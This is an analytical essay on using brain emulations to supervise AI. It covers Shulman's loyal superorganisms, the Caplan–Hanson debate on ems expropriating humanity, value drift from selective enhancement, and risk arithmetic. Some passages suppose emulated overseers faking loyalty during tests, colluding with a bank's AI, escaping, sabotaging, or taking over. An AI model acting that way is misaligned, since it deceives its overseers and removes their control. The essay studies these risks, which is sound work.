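Shulman's superorganism is a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Shulman argues that competition would favour such groups. When anyone can copy a worker, wages fall until they barely cover the worker's hardware, and a small advantage in productivity decides who can afford to exist. Groups whose members accept deletion can use copies saved at their peak and discard failed experiments, so they would outbid emulations that want to stay alive. A country could ban superorganisms, but if economies doubled every few weeks, a rival that allowed them might soon dominate.

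In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that people who share the same values can still coordinate badly, and that keeping values the same across a large group takes a lot of resources. Short-lived copies of a single emulation would also innovate less than emulations that adapt to different tasks. He thinks property rights and contracts would provide most of the gains, because an emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy is made.

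Hanson's reply is largely convincing for supervision. The bank needs auditors who will stop work after an hour, not auditors who would die for the clan, and a contract might be enough to get them to stop. But Shulman is mainly concerned with governments, where uniform loyalty would be much more valuable to whoever commanded it.

Teams of emulations could help rival states control a dangerous technology together. Suppose two governments want to restrict it but don't trust each other's inspectors. Shulman proposes joint teams with emulations from each side, running inside a program whose code everyone can read, so that neither side can tamper with them. The teams could search anywhere for violations but could send only short, public messages, which would leave little room for hidden codes. Each member could raise an alarm independently. Operators would regularly restore the whole team to a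 saved state so that the inspectors couldn't retain military secrets. Governments could use such teams to check for secret AI projects. Biological inspectors would find it much harder to do this without learning things they shouldn't.

The same methods could support a tyranny. Shulman describes a government that copies one saved emulation billions of times to staff its army, police and bureaucracy, and replaces each copy before its opinions can change. It could assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. The saved emulation's loyalties would determine whether the copies enforced a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who may eventually refuse an order, but identical copies might all keep obeying.

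Unity could also make war more likely. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's people. Individuals who value their own lives would regard that as a disaster, but a superorganism could rebuild its numbers on captured hardware and might count the deaths as routine deletions.

Competition could override human values even without a tyrant. If a change to the emulation software raised productivity but risked causing insanity or altering the emulations' aims, groups that refused it might be unable to pay for their hardware. Shulman thinks that a united world government of emulations could stop this competition, and that people should therefore shape the first emulations through careful selection and testing. In Forethought's proposal for reset copies, a majority vote among many copies can cancel out random changes in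 their values, but it would preserve a bad aim that they all started with.

Staffing a government from many originals would offer some protection, because one clan might refuse an order that another would obey without question. But it would not protect people outside the government if the ruling clans agreed among themselves. The joint teams that Shulman designed to enforce treaties could then enforce that agreement on everyone else.

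## Whether humans could trust the emulations, and whether enhancement would destroy that trust

An emulated auditor with the authority to stop the bank's AI could misuse that authority. A group of auditors running at 1,000 times human speed could spend a subjective year planning to take over the bank, and its human managers would have less than nine hours to find out. The auditors could also let the AI steal in return for a share of the money. Biological people would therefore face the problem of controlling the emulations before the emulations could help them control AI.

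### Why people might trust a copied person

A faithful emulation starts with the memories, attachments and conscience of someone who grew up among other people. If the original wants a safe future for her children, so does the emulation. Developers who build an AI from scratch have to instil such aims through training and then find out whether they succeeded.

People also have long experience judging one another. If an accountant has refused bribes for thirty years, her employer has good evidence of how her emulation would behave, and could gather more by repeatedly testing copies of the emulation.

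The people in charge could also choose whom to copy. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, suggest choosing the first person to copy much as NASA chose its first astronauts. Candidates would be competent researchers aged 21 to 65 who volunteered. Project staff and their families could not apply, because they might feel pressured to volunteer. A training period would let the examiners get to know the candidates and give the candidates time to back out. The paper favours people who have long been happy with their lives, care about everyone's welfare and have little interest in power.

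It also favours people who are passive and dislike conflict, which could be a serious weakness in an overseer. An auditor with that temperament might hesitate to stop a profitable AI if the bank's managers objected.

### How an emulation could differ from its original

All this evidence is about the original person, and early emulations may not be faithful copies. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, warns that they might loosely resemble "brain-damaged amnesiacs" whom developers had gradually altered to make them more productive. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, suggests that emulations might be able to do some human tasks but be alien in other ways. For example, such an emulation might audit accounts perfectly but feel no guilt about lying. Shulman points out that a business or state that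 waited for more trustworthy emulations could lose an enormous advantage to its rivals. A longer wait would make it more likely that somebody would use untrustworthy ones.

Even a perfect copy would live in conditions that nobody has experienced. The auditor would have a simulated body, colleagues who might be copies of herself, and a family who seemed to her to take a week to answer a question. Her affection for biological people could fade after a few hundred subjective years of barely hearing from them.

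An emulated accountant could have far more power than she ever had in her original job. Even if she had refused bribes for thirty years, an employer could infer little from that about what she would do if she could run the country. Many people have treated others cruelly once nobody could stop them, and an emulation would inherit the human capacity for malice along with the conscience that usually restrains it.

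Scanning might also attract the wrong volunteers. Current methods destroy the brain, so a living volunteer would have to accept death in exchange for a copy that might not work. If one candidate in twenty were reckless, and reckless candidates were ten times as likely to volunteer as the rest, about a third of the volunteers would be reckless. Developers could avoid this by scanning people who had agreed to have their brains preserved after a natural death, but those people could no longer take tests or go through Feygin and colleagues' training period.

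### Russell's objection to minds nobody understands

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell dismisses brain emulation in a single paragraph. Russell wants to design highly intelligent machines that never behave in ways that make people seriously unhappy. He thinks it would be hopeless to start with a highly intelligent black box and then look for a way to control it. He names two methods that guarantee people won't understand how the machine works, emulating brains and evolving programs by simulated selection. He says no more about them because he considers them "so obviously a bad idea".

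Russell proposes a machine that is uncertain what people want and learns about it from their behaviour. If someone reaches for the off switch, the machine takes this as evidence that it is doing something wrong, and so has a reason to let them turn it off. A baseline emulation would not be designed this way. It would have its own wishes, probably including a wish to stay alive.

In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that ems are basically human minds in robot brains and bodies, so any argument for rejecting them because people can't control them would also apply to humans. A reader answers that police, prisons and the death penalty might not work on ems. A court would have to decide, for example, whether to punish only the copy that committed a crime or every copy of the same person.

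Patients trust a surgeon without understanding the surgeon's brain, but society also relies on the surgeon being one person who has to sleep, can't think a thousand times faster than the police and has only one life. Emulation keeps the surgeon's character but removes those limits. Russell's dismissal is too quick for a single emulation running at ordinary speed, but it is much more convincing for a million fast ones.

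### Computer security and the order of research

The harm a disloyal emulation could do depends partly on how much hardware it could obtain. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation would be comparatively safe if the owners of computing time could enforce their property rights, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time were easy to steal. If a dishonest emulation working as a bank's auditor could break into 10,000 other machines, it could run a copy of itself on each one, but if it could not get out of the bank's computers, the bank could switch it off.

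Security also affects whether developers should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but more dangerous if those computers are bound to remain insecure. They lean towards thinking the computers can be secured, and tentatively recommend open research and free software.

They also think emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson had a similar reason for wanting computing power to mature last. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, less confidently, scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, which would increase the initial number of emulations. A larger starting population would presumably make it harder for one person's copies to dominate.

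Slow emulations would be easier for biological people to control, but they would be worse at supervising fast AI. A government that limited their speed for safety would give up much of the benefit it wanted from them.

### Caplan and Hanson on whether emulations would spare humans

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson gives a reason to hope that emulations would leave biological people alone. Humans would own everything at the start, so they could live on their investments like retired people. Workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because this would threaten the legal, financial and political systems everyone depends on, and partly because they have personal ties to retirees. Emulations that shared such systems and ties with humans might hold back for the same reasons.

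In June 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, objected on the website Econlib that ems would experience millennia in a single human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, Caplan put the chance for the whole year at around 40%. The figure follows if a human year holds about 100 generations. Humans keep their property only if every generation leaves it alone, so the chance that they lose it is

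1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that Caplan wanted more reassurance than the book offered. A "reasonable hope" was not a promise, and Hanson could say little about what would happen after the em era, which might last only a year or two. Caplan answered on Econlib that guarantees were irrelevant. The calculation implied that ems would probably wipe out humans about a year into their era, and Caplan asked whether it was wrong and, if so, why.

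The two debated in public that October. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had admitted to a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year. Hanson replied in the comments that he had meant at most 30%. Even as an upper limit, that is a very high risk to accept in exchange for better supervision of AI.

Hanson's point about institutions and Caplan's arithmetic are compatible. Shared courts and markets might be why the risk per generation is as low as 0.5%, and a risk that low can still add up. Shared institutions may also protect humans less than they protect ems. Governments have often confiscated the property of one ethnic or religious group while still enforcing everyone else's contracts, and ems could treat biological people the same way. Hanson accepts that, with enough change, ems could eventually see humans more as humans see animals. Scientific American's *Should We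 Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* is more pessimistic and predicts that very intelligent uploads will work out how to take all of humans' income.

Caplan thought people would copy only the docile, so he didn't expect ems to rebel. On Econlib, he compared ems with farm animals, which people breed for docility. According to Creators' *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, a column about the debate, Hanson thought chief executives would still want the most brilliant workers, who might be cutthroats. Hanson also read about the economics of slavery, and reported in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that he could find no reason to expect ems so docile that they lacked human-like personalities.

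If Caplan is right, the emulations would be less dangerous to humans but might be worse at supervising AI. An auditor who never defies her employer may not defy a persuasive AI either. The bank would need auditors who obey the right people and resist everyone else, which general docility doesn't provide.

### What the 39% depends on

Caplan's calculation treats the risk as constant and the generations as independent. If the risk in generation k is p_k, and each generation's choice is independent of the others, the chance of expropriation within n generations is

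1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

The table shows what happens over 100 generations under different assumptions. In every row, the risk in the first generation is 0.5%.

| Assumption | Chance of expropriation |
|---|---|
| The risk stays at 0.5% | 39% |
| The risk grows by a fiftieth of its value each generation | 79% |
| The risk shrinks by a twentieth of its value each generation | 9% |
| Ems are either hostile (5% likely), with a 10% risk in each generation, or harmless | 5% |

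Caplan thought the risk would probably rise. In a shorter assessment on Econlib, he predicted that ems would develop a separate identity and social network within a few of their own generations. They would vastly outnumber the humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. The risk could instead fall if ems came to depend more on property rights the longer they lived under them. In the third row, the total would stay below 10% no matter how long the em era lasted.

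The last row drops the assumption of independence. Each generation of ems would inherit much the same minds, laws and habits as the one before, so its choice would be strong evidence of what the next would do. After 20 peaceful generations, the chance that the ems were hostile would have dropped from 5% to about 0.6%. If the risk per generation is constant but unknown, the total risk is always lower than it would be if each generation independently faced the average risk.

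The number of generations is also uncertain. At 1,000 times human speed and 25 years to a generation, 40 generations would pass in a calendar year, and a constant risk of 0.5% per generation would add up to 18%. But emulations don't age, so they may not have generations at all. Some of those alive after 1,000 subjective years might still remember growing up with human parents.

The 39% figure is therefore an illustration and a poor forecast, but Caplan is right that a society that looks stable to its own members could still change dangerously within one human year. If human inspectors visited monthly, more than 80 years would pass for the emulations between visits. An oversight body could slow the change among its own staff by resetting them after every job, but it could not reset all the other emulations.

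### Selecting among altered copies

Even a loyal emulation may be far less intelligent than the AI it watches if it hasn't been enhanced. Enhancement is the main way to close that gap, but developers who didn't understand the brain well enough to redesign it would have to enhance emulations by trial and error.

Developers could copy an emulation 1,000 times, make a small random change to each copy's brain, and give all the copies the same tests. One change might strengthen the connections in a certain region, and another might make connections adjust faster during learning. Most changes would do nothing or cause damage. The developers would keep the copy with the best score and repeat the process with it. After enough rounds, they might have an emulation much more intelligent than any human, without knowing why the changes worked.

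This combines the two methods that Russell rejects, because it applies simulated selection to an emulated brain.

Enhancement also risks value drift, a gradual change in a mind's aims. The same brain circuits can affect both intelligence and character, but an intelligence test doesn't measure character. A copy that cared less about her family might spend less time worrying about them and so score higher. The developers would then choose her and pass that change on to later copies.

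Drift accumulates faster when the tests select for it. Suppose each round moves some trait, such as sympathy for strangers, by one small step. If the steps go up or down at random, the trait will typically be √n steps from its starting point after n rounds, which is 10 steps after 100 rounds. If the tests consistently favour less sympathy, it will be n steps away, which is 100 steps after the same number of rounds.

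The developers could also test for loyalty, but they would then be selecting copies that pass loyalty tests, some because they were loyal and others because they had worked out what the examiners wanted. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that an emulation could behave well during testing to improve its chances of release, much as a prisoner can follow prison rules without sharing the aims behind them. Enhanced emulations would be better at faking loyalty than the examiners would be at detecting it.

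### Going slowly or stopping early

One proposal is to leave long intervals between rounds of enhancement, so that each enhanced version has time to study how it has changed and find safer ways to continue. On fast hardware, this takes little calendar time. If each round took one subjective year of tests and ten of study, 100 rounds at 1,000 times human speed would take a little over a calendar year. But a rival who skipped the study would finish in about five weeks.

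The intervals also help only if the enhanced version still wants to prevent drift. If it had come to care less about strangers, it might regard the change as an improvement. The developers could restore the unaltered original each time and ask her to judge the latest version, so that small changes didn't build up unnoticed. After many rounds, though, she would be judging a mind far more intelligent than her own, which is the problem enhancement was meant to solve.

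Another proposal is to stop enhancing the emulations after a modest gain, while they still resemble people whom others know. They could then supervise AI themselves or work on designing a safe one. Stopping early limits how far they drift, but also how much of the gap with AI they can close.

Both proposals require everyone who can alter emulations to show the same restraint. This would be much easier to enforce if the technology had a single owner, or if a government regulated it strictly, than if anyone could download the software. Eckersley and Sandberg's tentative case for openness is therefore weaker for tools that alter emulations than for tools that only run them. Concentrated ownership is also dangerous, because the owner would decide whom the emulations were loyal to.

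### Using untrustworthy emulations to make trustworthy ones

Shulman (2012) considers whether developers could use early, unreliable emulations to develop better ones. Trustworthy emulations could do the work of a human development team 100 times as fast on hardware 100 times as powerful. Humans would have to check the work of untrusted emulations to prevent escape or sabotage, which would slow progress, but Shulman argues that large gains in speed would still be possible.

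The gain depends on how much of the work has to wait for humans. If a share h of a project still runs at human speed and emulations do the rest 100 times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / 100).

With h at 10%, the factor is about 9, and a ten-year project takes a little over a year. With h at 1%, the factor is 50, and the project takes ten weeks. Most of the benefit therefore comes from finding work that humans can check quickly. For example, they could compare a new model of a neuron with recordings from real neurons. It would be much harder to check that a finished emulation had kept the conscience of the person it was copied from, or that the untrusted emulations had not hidden a flaw in it.

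Shulman's method also relies on slow biological people supervising fast minds that they don't trust, which emulated overseers are supposed to make unnecessary. If people can safely supervise emulations this way, they might be able to supervise AI too. Emulations could still be easier to supervise, because they might be no more intelligent than their supervisors. But in that case the method would be a way to repair poor copies of human minds, and would offer much less protection against enhanced emulations.

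### The trade-off between loyalty and ability

The least altered emulations are the easiest to trust, but they are also the least able to supervise an AI more intelligent than they are. Each round of enhancement may make emulations better at recognising harm, but it also makes them less like the person they were copied from, so knowledge of that person becomes weaker evidence of the emulations' character.

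Multiplying p_t, the chance that overseers examine a harmful action in time, by p_r, the chance that they then recognise the harm, gives the chance that they stop it only if they are loyal. If L is the probability that they are, the chance becomes

L × p_t × p_r.

The table uses made-up values, with p_t at 90%.

| Overseers | Loyal | Recognise the harm | Stop the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline emulations | 95% | 1% | 0.9% |
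| Enhanced emulations | 60% | 50% | 27% |

By this measure, the enhanced emulations are about 30 times better, though people can trust them much less. But the measure treats disloyal overseers as merely ineffective. In the second row, there is a 40% chance that people have given authority over their AI to superhuman minds that don't side with them, so they might well prefer the weaker supervision.

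Better software tools could ease the trade-off. A program that searches code for suspicious patterns raises p_r without changing anyone's brain. But biological overseers can use such programs too, and the tools may contain AI that somebody has to check.

### What people would owe the emulations

Bradley and Saad use a fictional company, OpenMind, to show how badly testing and deletion could harm a conscious emulation. OpenMind builds an emulation called Emma from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company repeatedly makes her think she has escaped, watches what she does, then erases her memory and adjusts her brain if it dislikes her choices. It also makes short-lived copies of her to solve parts of a problem. By the time she is ready for release without restrictions, she and her copies have gone through more than ten billion subjective years of testing.

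Bradley and Saad describe ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs her. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, and deceives, brainwashes, spies on, exploits and confines her. It also stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. Many of the measures that would make emulated overseers trustworthy involve treatment on this list. Testing their honesty realistically means deceiving them, sealing their workplaces means confining them, and selecting among altered brains means creating large numbers of damaged people and then destroying them.

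A company might reply that it could make up for the harm by giving Emma a great deal of pleasure. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would do this. By comparison, most meat buyers prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that had good lives. They add that a later benefit doesn't undo a wrong, and that pleasure for one copy doesn't help a copy the company has already deleted. Saving backups might make deletion less serious, but the company would then have to decide when to make them and how to avoid eventually destroying them too.

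They are just as sceptical of the argument that mistreating emulations prevents something worse, such as a less scrupulous company getting there first. If every company reasoned this way, together they would create the race each feared. The argument is stronger if emulated overseers could prevent an AI catastrophe, but its supporters would first have to show that the overseers would work.

Consent is a problem for Emma because nobody could ask her before she existed, and the company shapes her opinions afterwards. It would be less of a problem for a faithful copy of a single volunteer, who would remember agreeing to the work and could have agreed in advance to tests that would deceive her, as some participants in psychology experiments do. She would also need less brainwashing, since she would already have the values that people chose her for. But she might change her mind once she knew what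 the life was like. Feygin and colleagues worry that a donor who regretted the decision could neither undo the upload nor, under some ethical rules, have the emulation switched off.

Enhancement would weaken the volunteer's consent as well as humans' trust in the emulation. She could agree to have her brain altered, but she could not consent on behalf of the person she might become after 100 rounds of changes.

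Caplan thinks the worry is misplaced because he doubts that ems would be conscious. He says they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. Bradley and Saad reply to such doubts that, on current evidence, it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as an ordinary human's. At 1%, deleting a million auditors would be as bad in expectation as killing 10,000 people. Developers would face these questions before emulating any human, because they would practise on animals first. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, accepts that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them.

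Mistreatment might also make emulations worse overseers. Caplan argued that fear can motivate even complex work when workers can't quit, and gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists. Hanson answered that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour, and that people who must think carefully or take initiative need other motives. Hanson's view fits auditing better, because a frightened auditor has a strong reason to tell her employers what they want to hear. Emulations who knew that people had mistreated earlier copies would also have a reason to rebel.

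Bradley and Saad tentatively suggest legal protections for AI systems that may have moral interests, and a tax that would rise with the strength of the evidence for those interests and the severity of the system's treatment. Some protections would fit supervision fairly well. The law could entitle an emulated auditor to quit, to know roughly what kinds of tests she would face, and to be stored instead of deleted. Voting rights would be much harder to grant. If every copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most hardware could win any election. One vote for each original person would prevent that, but a thousand copies of that person who had led different lives might not agree on how to use it.

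## Whether fast emulations would gain time for safety research

Emulated people could also be useful before there is any advanced AI to supervise. If emulated researchers worked out how to build an AI that people can control, people would depend less on the loyalty and judgement of its supervisors. Fast emulations would have far more subjective time for this work than biological researchers, but other emulations could work just as fast on building advanced AI.

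### A four-year lead

The United States had nuclear weapons four years before any other country. In the 2011 talk, Salamon imagined a project with a similar lead in emulation. If it could run its researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures before a rival had emulations. A lead of L calendar years at s times human speed gives L × s subjective years. Bostrom's example in *Superintelligence* is a six-month lead at 100,000 times human speed, or 50,000 subjective years.

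*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 discussion of a plan to upload people before 2040, explains that emulation is appealing because developers could "simply" run safety researchers faster. Most other proposals for gaining time would slow AI down or make the researchers more productive.

A thousand times human speed may be far too optimistic. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that current hardware could run an emulation at about five times human speed. At that speed, each 0.1-millisecond step of the simulation has to finish within 20 microseconds. On a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, computing the neurons alone takes about 11 microseconds, so ten times human speed, which allows 10 microseconds per step, is out of reach. A four-year lead would give emulations running at five times human speed 20 subjective years. Specialised hardware might run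 them much faster, but the leader would have to build it before the lead ran out.

Emulated researchers might also make poor use of a 4,000-year lead. Hanson expects ems to become inflexible within a few subjective centuries and lose their jobs to younger ones. If each researcher did good work for 200 years, the lead would cover 20 successive careers, and each new generation would have to learn what the last one knew. Isolation is another danger. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* mentions the possibility of running an upload 10,000 times faster than everything else until it goes insane, but argues that any competent scheme would avoid this. A team of emulations running at the same speed would at least be able to talk to each other.

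The time gained also depends on the kind of lead. If emulations run at 1,000 times human speed, a project that is the only one to have them for four years gains the full 4,000 subjective years. But if two projects acquire emulations on the same day, and one is ahead by four years of AI research done at human speed, the other can do that research in 35 hours.

### Why speed alone does not put safety first

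Emulated researchers can speed up AI development as well as safety research. Suppose one team needs 30 years of thinking to learn how to control an advanced AI, and an equally large team needs 20 years to build it. At human speed, the AI arrives ten years before anyone knows how to control it. If both teams are emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, building the AI takes about 7 days and learning to control it takes about 11, so the AI still arrives first.

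Let W_s be the subjective researcher-years that control requires, and W_c the number that building the AI requires. If N emulations run at s times human speed and a share f of them work on safety, the safety work takes W_s / (f × N × s) calendar years. The AI takes W_c / ((1 − f) × N × s). Safety therefore comes first if

f / (1 − f) > W_s / W_c.

The number of researchers, N, and their speed, s, cancel out, so neither affects the share who must work on safety, f. In the example, that share would have to be more than 60%. If control took ten times as much work as building the AI, it would have to exceed about 91%. A single project far ahead of its rivals could choose to put that many of its researchers on safety. In a competitive world, no single project could set f, because it depends on what all the projects do.

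Moving a few researchers to safety could still help a lot. In *Researcher returns diminish*, a blog post defending *The Age of Em*, Hanson reports that in some cases progress has grown roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. Under this rule, if 4 of 100 researchers worked on safety and the other 96 on building AI, moving 12 of the 96 to safety would double the pace of safety research and slow the AI work by only about 6%.

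Speed also shortens the delay needed for safety research. In the example with two equal teams, biological researchers would need everyone to hold back the AI for ten years, while researchers running at 1,000 times human speed would need less than four days. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a similar point about neuromorphic AI, which might be quicker to build than other AI but more dangerous. Fast emulations might lose less calendar time by waiting for a safer design. Governments could probably agree to a four-day pause more easily than to a ten-year one, though fast emulations would experience the four days as ten years and might be just as impatient.

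### Slower computers, in subjective time

Speed does change how much thinking researchers can do before computers improve. If total computing power doubles every D calendar years, a researcher running at s times human speed experiences s × D years per doubling. Epoch AI's figure of 2.6-fold annual growth in computing capacity implies a doubling about every 8.7 months. Hanson's em economy doubles every month or faster, and computing power might grow with it.

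| Researcher's speed | Computing power doubles every | Subjective time per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 8.7 months | 8.7 months |
| 1,000 times human speed | 8.7 months | 725 years |
| 1,000 times human speed | 1 month | 83 years |
| 5 times human speed | 1 month | 5 months |

If hardware doubled every month, emulations would need to run at more than about nine times human speed to have more time to think per doubling than today's researchers. At five times human speed, hardware would seem to them to improve faster than it does to researchers now.

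The gain at 1,000 times human speed also depends on factories speeding up less than thought does. If emulated engineers made computing power grow 1,000 times as fast as it does now, it would double every six hours, and they would experience the same 8.7 months per doubling as engineers do today. Hanson thinks such fast growth is unlikely. The estimate of a few weeks per doubling comes partly from how long factories take to duplicate their own mass, and he argues that running emulations faster should not add much to growth.

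Salamon expects that fast emulations would favour theory over brute force, which is more plausible if hardware improves slowly in subjective time. Brute-force methods use a lot of computing to try many designs and keep what works, so developers need not understand the result. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks abundant hardware makes such methods more likely and probably increases the danger. Researchers with 83 subjective years between hardware doublings would have a reason to study the AI they had instead of waiting for a bigger computer.

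But an emulation's thinking uses computing power too. If an emulation needs 10^18 operations per subjective second, one subjective year of thought would occupy the whole Colossus cluster for almost four days. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations at five times human speed. They would do the thinking of 25,000 people and leave no chips for experiments. Thought would then be scarce, and Salamon's argument works only if emulations come to need much less computing power.

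The chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, according to the essay's calculations. A safety project with a limited budget would get far more work from the AI than from an emulation, if it could trust the AI to do it properly. GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety tasks is a reason to keep some researchers with human motives.

Slower hardware progress could also make the arrival of AI less sudden. If computers are already much more powerful than a new AI needs, the AI can immediately run very fast or in many copies. Bostrom calls this a hardware overhang. Emulated researchers would have time to find a workable design soon after hardware became good enough to run it, which would leave a smaller overhang. However, a society of emulations would already have built enormous numbers of computers to run its members. If an AI needed a thousandth as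 much computing as an emulation, anyone who took over one emulation's hardware could run 1,000 copies of the AI on it.

### How long the em era might last

Some readers of *The Age of Em* told Hanson that ems would invent ordinary AI within hours. In the strongest version of this objection, a million em researchers, each 100 times as good as the average, run at a million times human speed. About a thousand average researchers had been working on AI before, so progress would be 100 billion times faster, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

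*Researcher returns diminish* gives several replies. A million ems at that speed would cost as much as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously first. Ems could also speed up research in most other fields, except where physical processes limit it. Formal research produces only a small part of innovation. Returns also diminish as researchers are added or sped up, but this reply is weaker than it looks. Even the square root of 100 billion, a speedup of about 316,000, would fit three centuries into a little over eight hours. Hanson's case therefore depends mostly on cost and on the parts of innovation that researchers can't do by thinking.

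The post estimates that human-level AI was about three centuries away at past rates of progress, or 20 doublings of a world economy that doubles every 15 years. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, which would take ten months if the economy doubled monthly. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those months as 833 years, while biological researchers would have taken 150 years to make the same progress. Each researcher would therefore have more than five times as long to think about safety for each step towards AI. If half the growth came from making more ems rather than from better technology, the era would last twice as long.

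A comment under the post says it "has aged badly", which is true of the three-century estimate. AI already chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts. If only one doubling remained when ems arrived, they would have 83 subjective years at 1,000 times human speed, or five months at five times.

### Experiments that cannot be hurried

If training a new AI takes three months, an emulated researcher running at 1,000 times human speed waits 250 subjective years for the result. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* lists building equipment, running experiments and working out what is missing as major limits on the pace of emulation research. Faster researchers could work out what is missing sooner, but they would still wait for the equipment and the results.

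Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and this changes the race between safety and AI development. Suppose again that learning to control an AI takes 30 years of thinking and building it takes 20. Suppose also that the safety team needs one calendar year of experiments and the AI team needs three.

| Researchers' speed | Control solved after | AI built after |
|---|---|---|
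| Human speed | 31 years | 23 years |
| 5 times human speed | 7 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 times human speed | 1.03 years | 3.02 years |

Here, speed lets the safety team finish first. But if the safety team needed three years of experiments and the AI team needed one, the AI would arrive two years before the safety work was done, even if both teams thought at 1,000 times human speed. Once researchers are fast enough, the team whose experiments take less time finishes first.

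Companies spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing for AI, which suggests that building it involves a lot of waiting for hardware. Emulated researchers might avoid this waiting by finding better algorithms through theory and small tests. Safety research faces another delay, because nobody can test a control method on an advanced AI until that AI exists. A team could spend 4,000 years on theory and settle on a plausible method that does not work.

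A short pause between training an AI and using it would therefore be especially valuable. One month would give emulated researchers running at 1,000 times human speed 83 subjective years to study the finished system. Many of their tests could be quick, since the AI would run fast too.

Emulations could speed up experiments that now have to wait for people. Eth describes proposals in which AI learns human values by observing people and receiving their feedback, and points out that fast emulations could supply much more of that feedback. A person who judges one answer a minute gets through 480 in an eight-hour day, while an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would need about 29 seconds. The judges, like overseers, would have to be emulations of many different people.

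### Rivals and the leader's lead

A leader's rivals may catch up sooner than it expects. In 2008, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Leads shrink when information leaks or competitors share technical standards, and they grow when early success makes later success easier or competitors work for longer before anyone compares their results.

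Fast emulations would do centuries of work before a rival saw any of it, so the leader might get very far ahead. But a leak would be much more damaging. Even with stolen American designs, Soviet scientists needed years to build their first atomic bomb. A spy who copied an emulated research team would get the researchers along with their results, and the copied researchers could start work for the rival that day.

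Hanson also doubts that a small team can make much progress by itself. In the 1960s, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart led a group that used its own inventions to develop better ones. In 1968 the group demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked text, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. Hanson concludes that most tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. A secretive emulation project could have thousands of researchers, but if they were copies of a few people, they might miss many of those insights.

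Without a clear leader, emulations could make the race worse. Salamon warned that an arms race rewards those who give up safety for speed. Eth thinks that Hanson's emulation economy, which would be more competitive than today's, might tighten the race and lead firms to treat safeguards as luxuries. But Eth, drawing on Hanson, also sees reasons to expect better decisions, because emulations would probably be more patient, less prone to mistakes, better coordinated and more concerned about disasters. Salamon added that minds that could live indefinitely might take a longer view. These traits would help emulations keep an agreement to pause, but firms would first have to want one. A leader could avoid the race by using its emulations to take control of everyone else, which Bostrom notes would allow unlimited time for safety work. People outside the project would then have to trust whoever controlled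 it.

### One dangerous transition or two

Going straight to de novo AI involves one dangerous transition, while building emulations first involves two. Whether the emulation route is safer depends on how much emulations would reduce the later risk from AI.

Let D be the risk of catastrophe on the direct route, a the risk from the arrival of emulations, and b the risk from the later AI if people survive the emulations. The total risk on the emulation route is

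1 − (1 − a)(1 − b),

which is lower than D only if

b < 1 − (1 − D) / (1 − a).

For illustration, if D is 30% and a is 10%, then b must be below about 22%, because 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.222) is about 0.30. Emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI by roughly a quarter just to offset the risk they added.

| Direct risk from AI | Risk from the arrival of emulations | Later AI risk must be below |
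|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 26% |
| 30% | 10% | 22% |
| 30% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 30% | Emulations cannot help |
| 60% | 10% | 56% |

If the direct risk is 60%, emulations need to reduce the later risk by only about 7% of its value. This is why, as *Superintelligence 27* notes, the emulation route looks better to people pessimistic about humans solving the control problem.

Good software tools and checkable standards lower D, because biological people could use them to control AI without emulations. A wide gap in speed or intelligence between AI and biological people raises D.

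The risk from emulations, a, depends mainly on loyalty. Careful selection, faithful copying and secure computers lower it, while enhancement and rapid social change raise it. A 30% chance that ems would exterminate humanity within a year, which is Hanson's upper limit, would rule out any benefit. Eth is more optimistic, doubting that the first emulations would immediately take over the world, because no human has managed to take over a world of more than seven billion people with human-level intelligence. This argument is more reassuring about a few emulations at ordinary speed than about millions of fast ones. *Superintelligence 27* suggests that progress in emulation could be unusually abrupt, which would give people less time to prepare.

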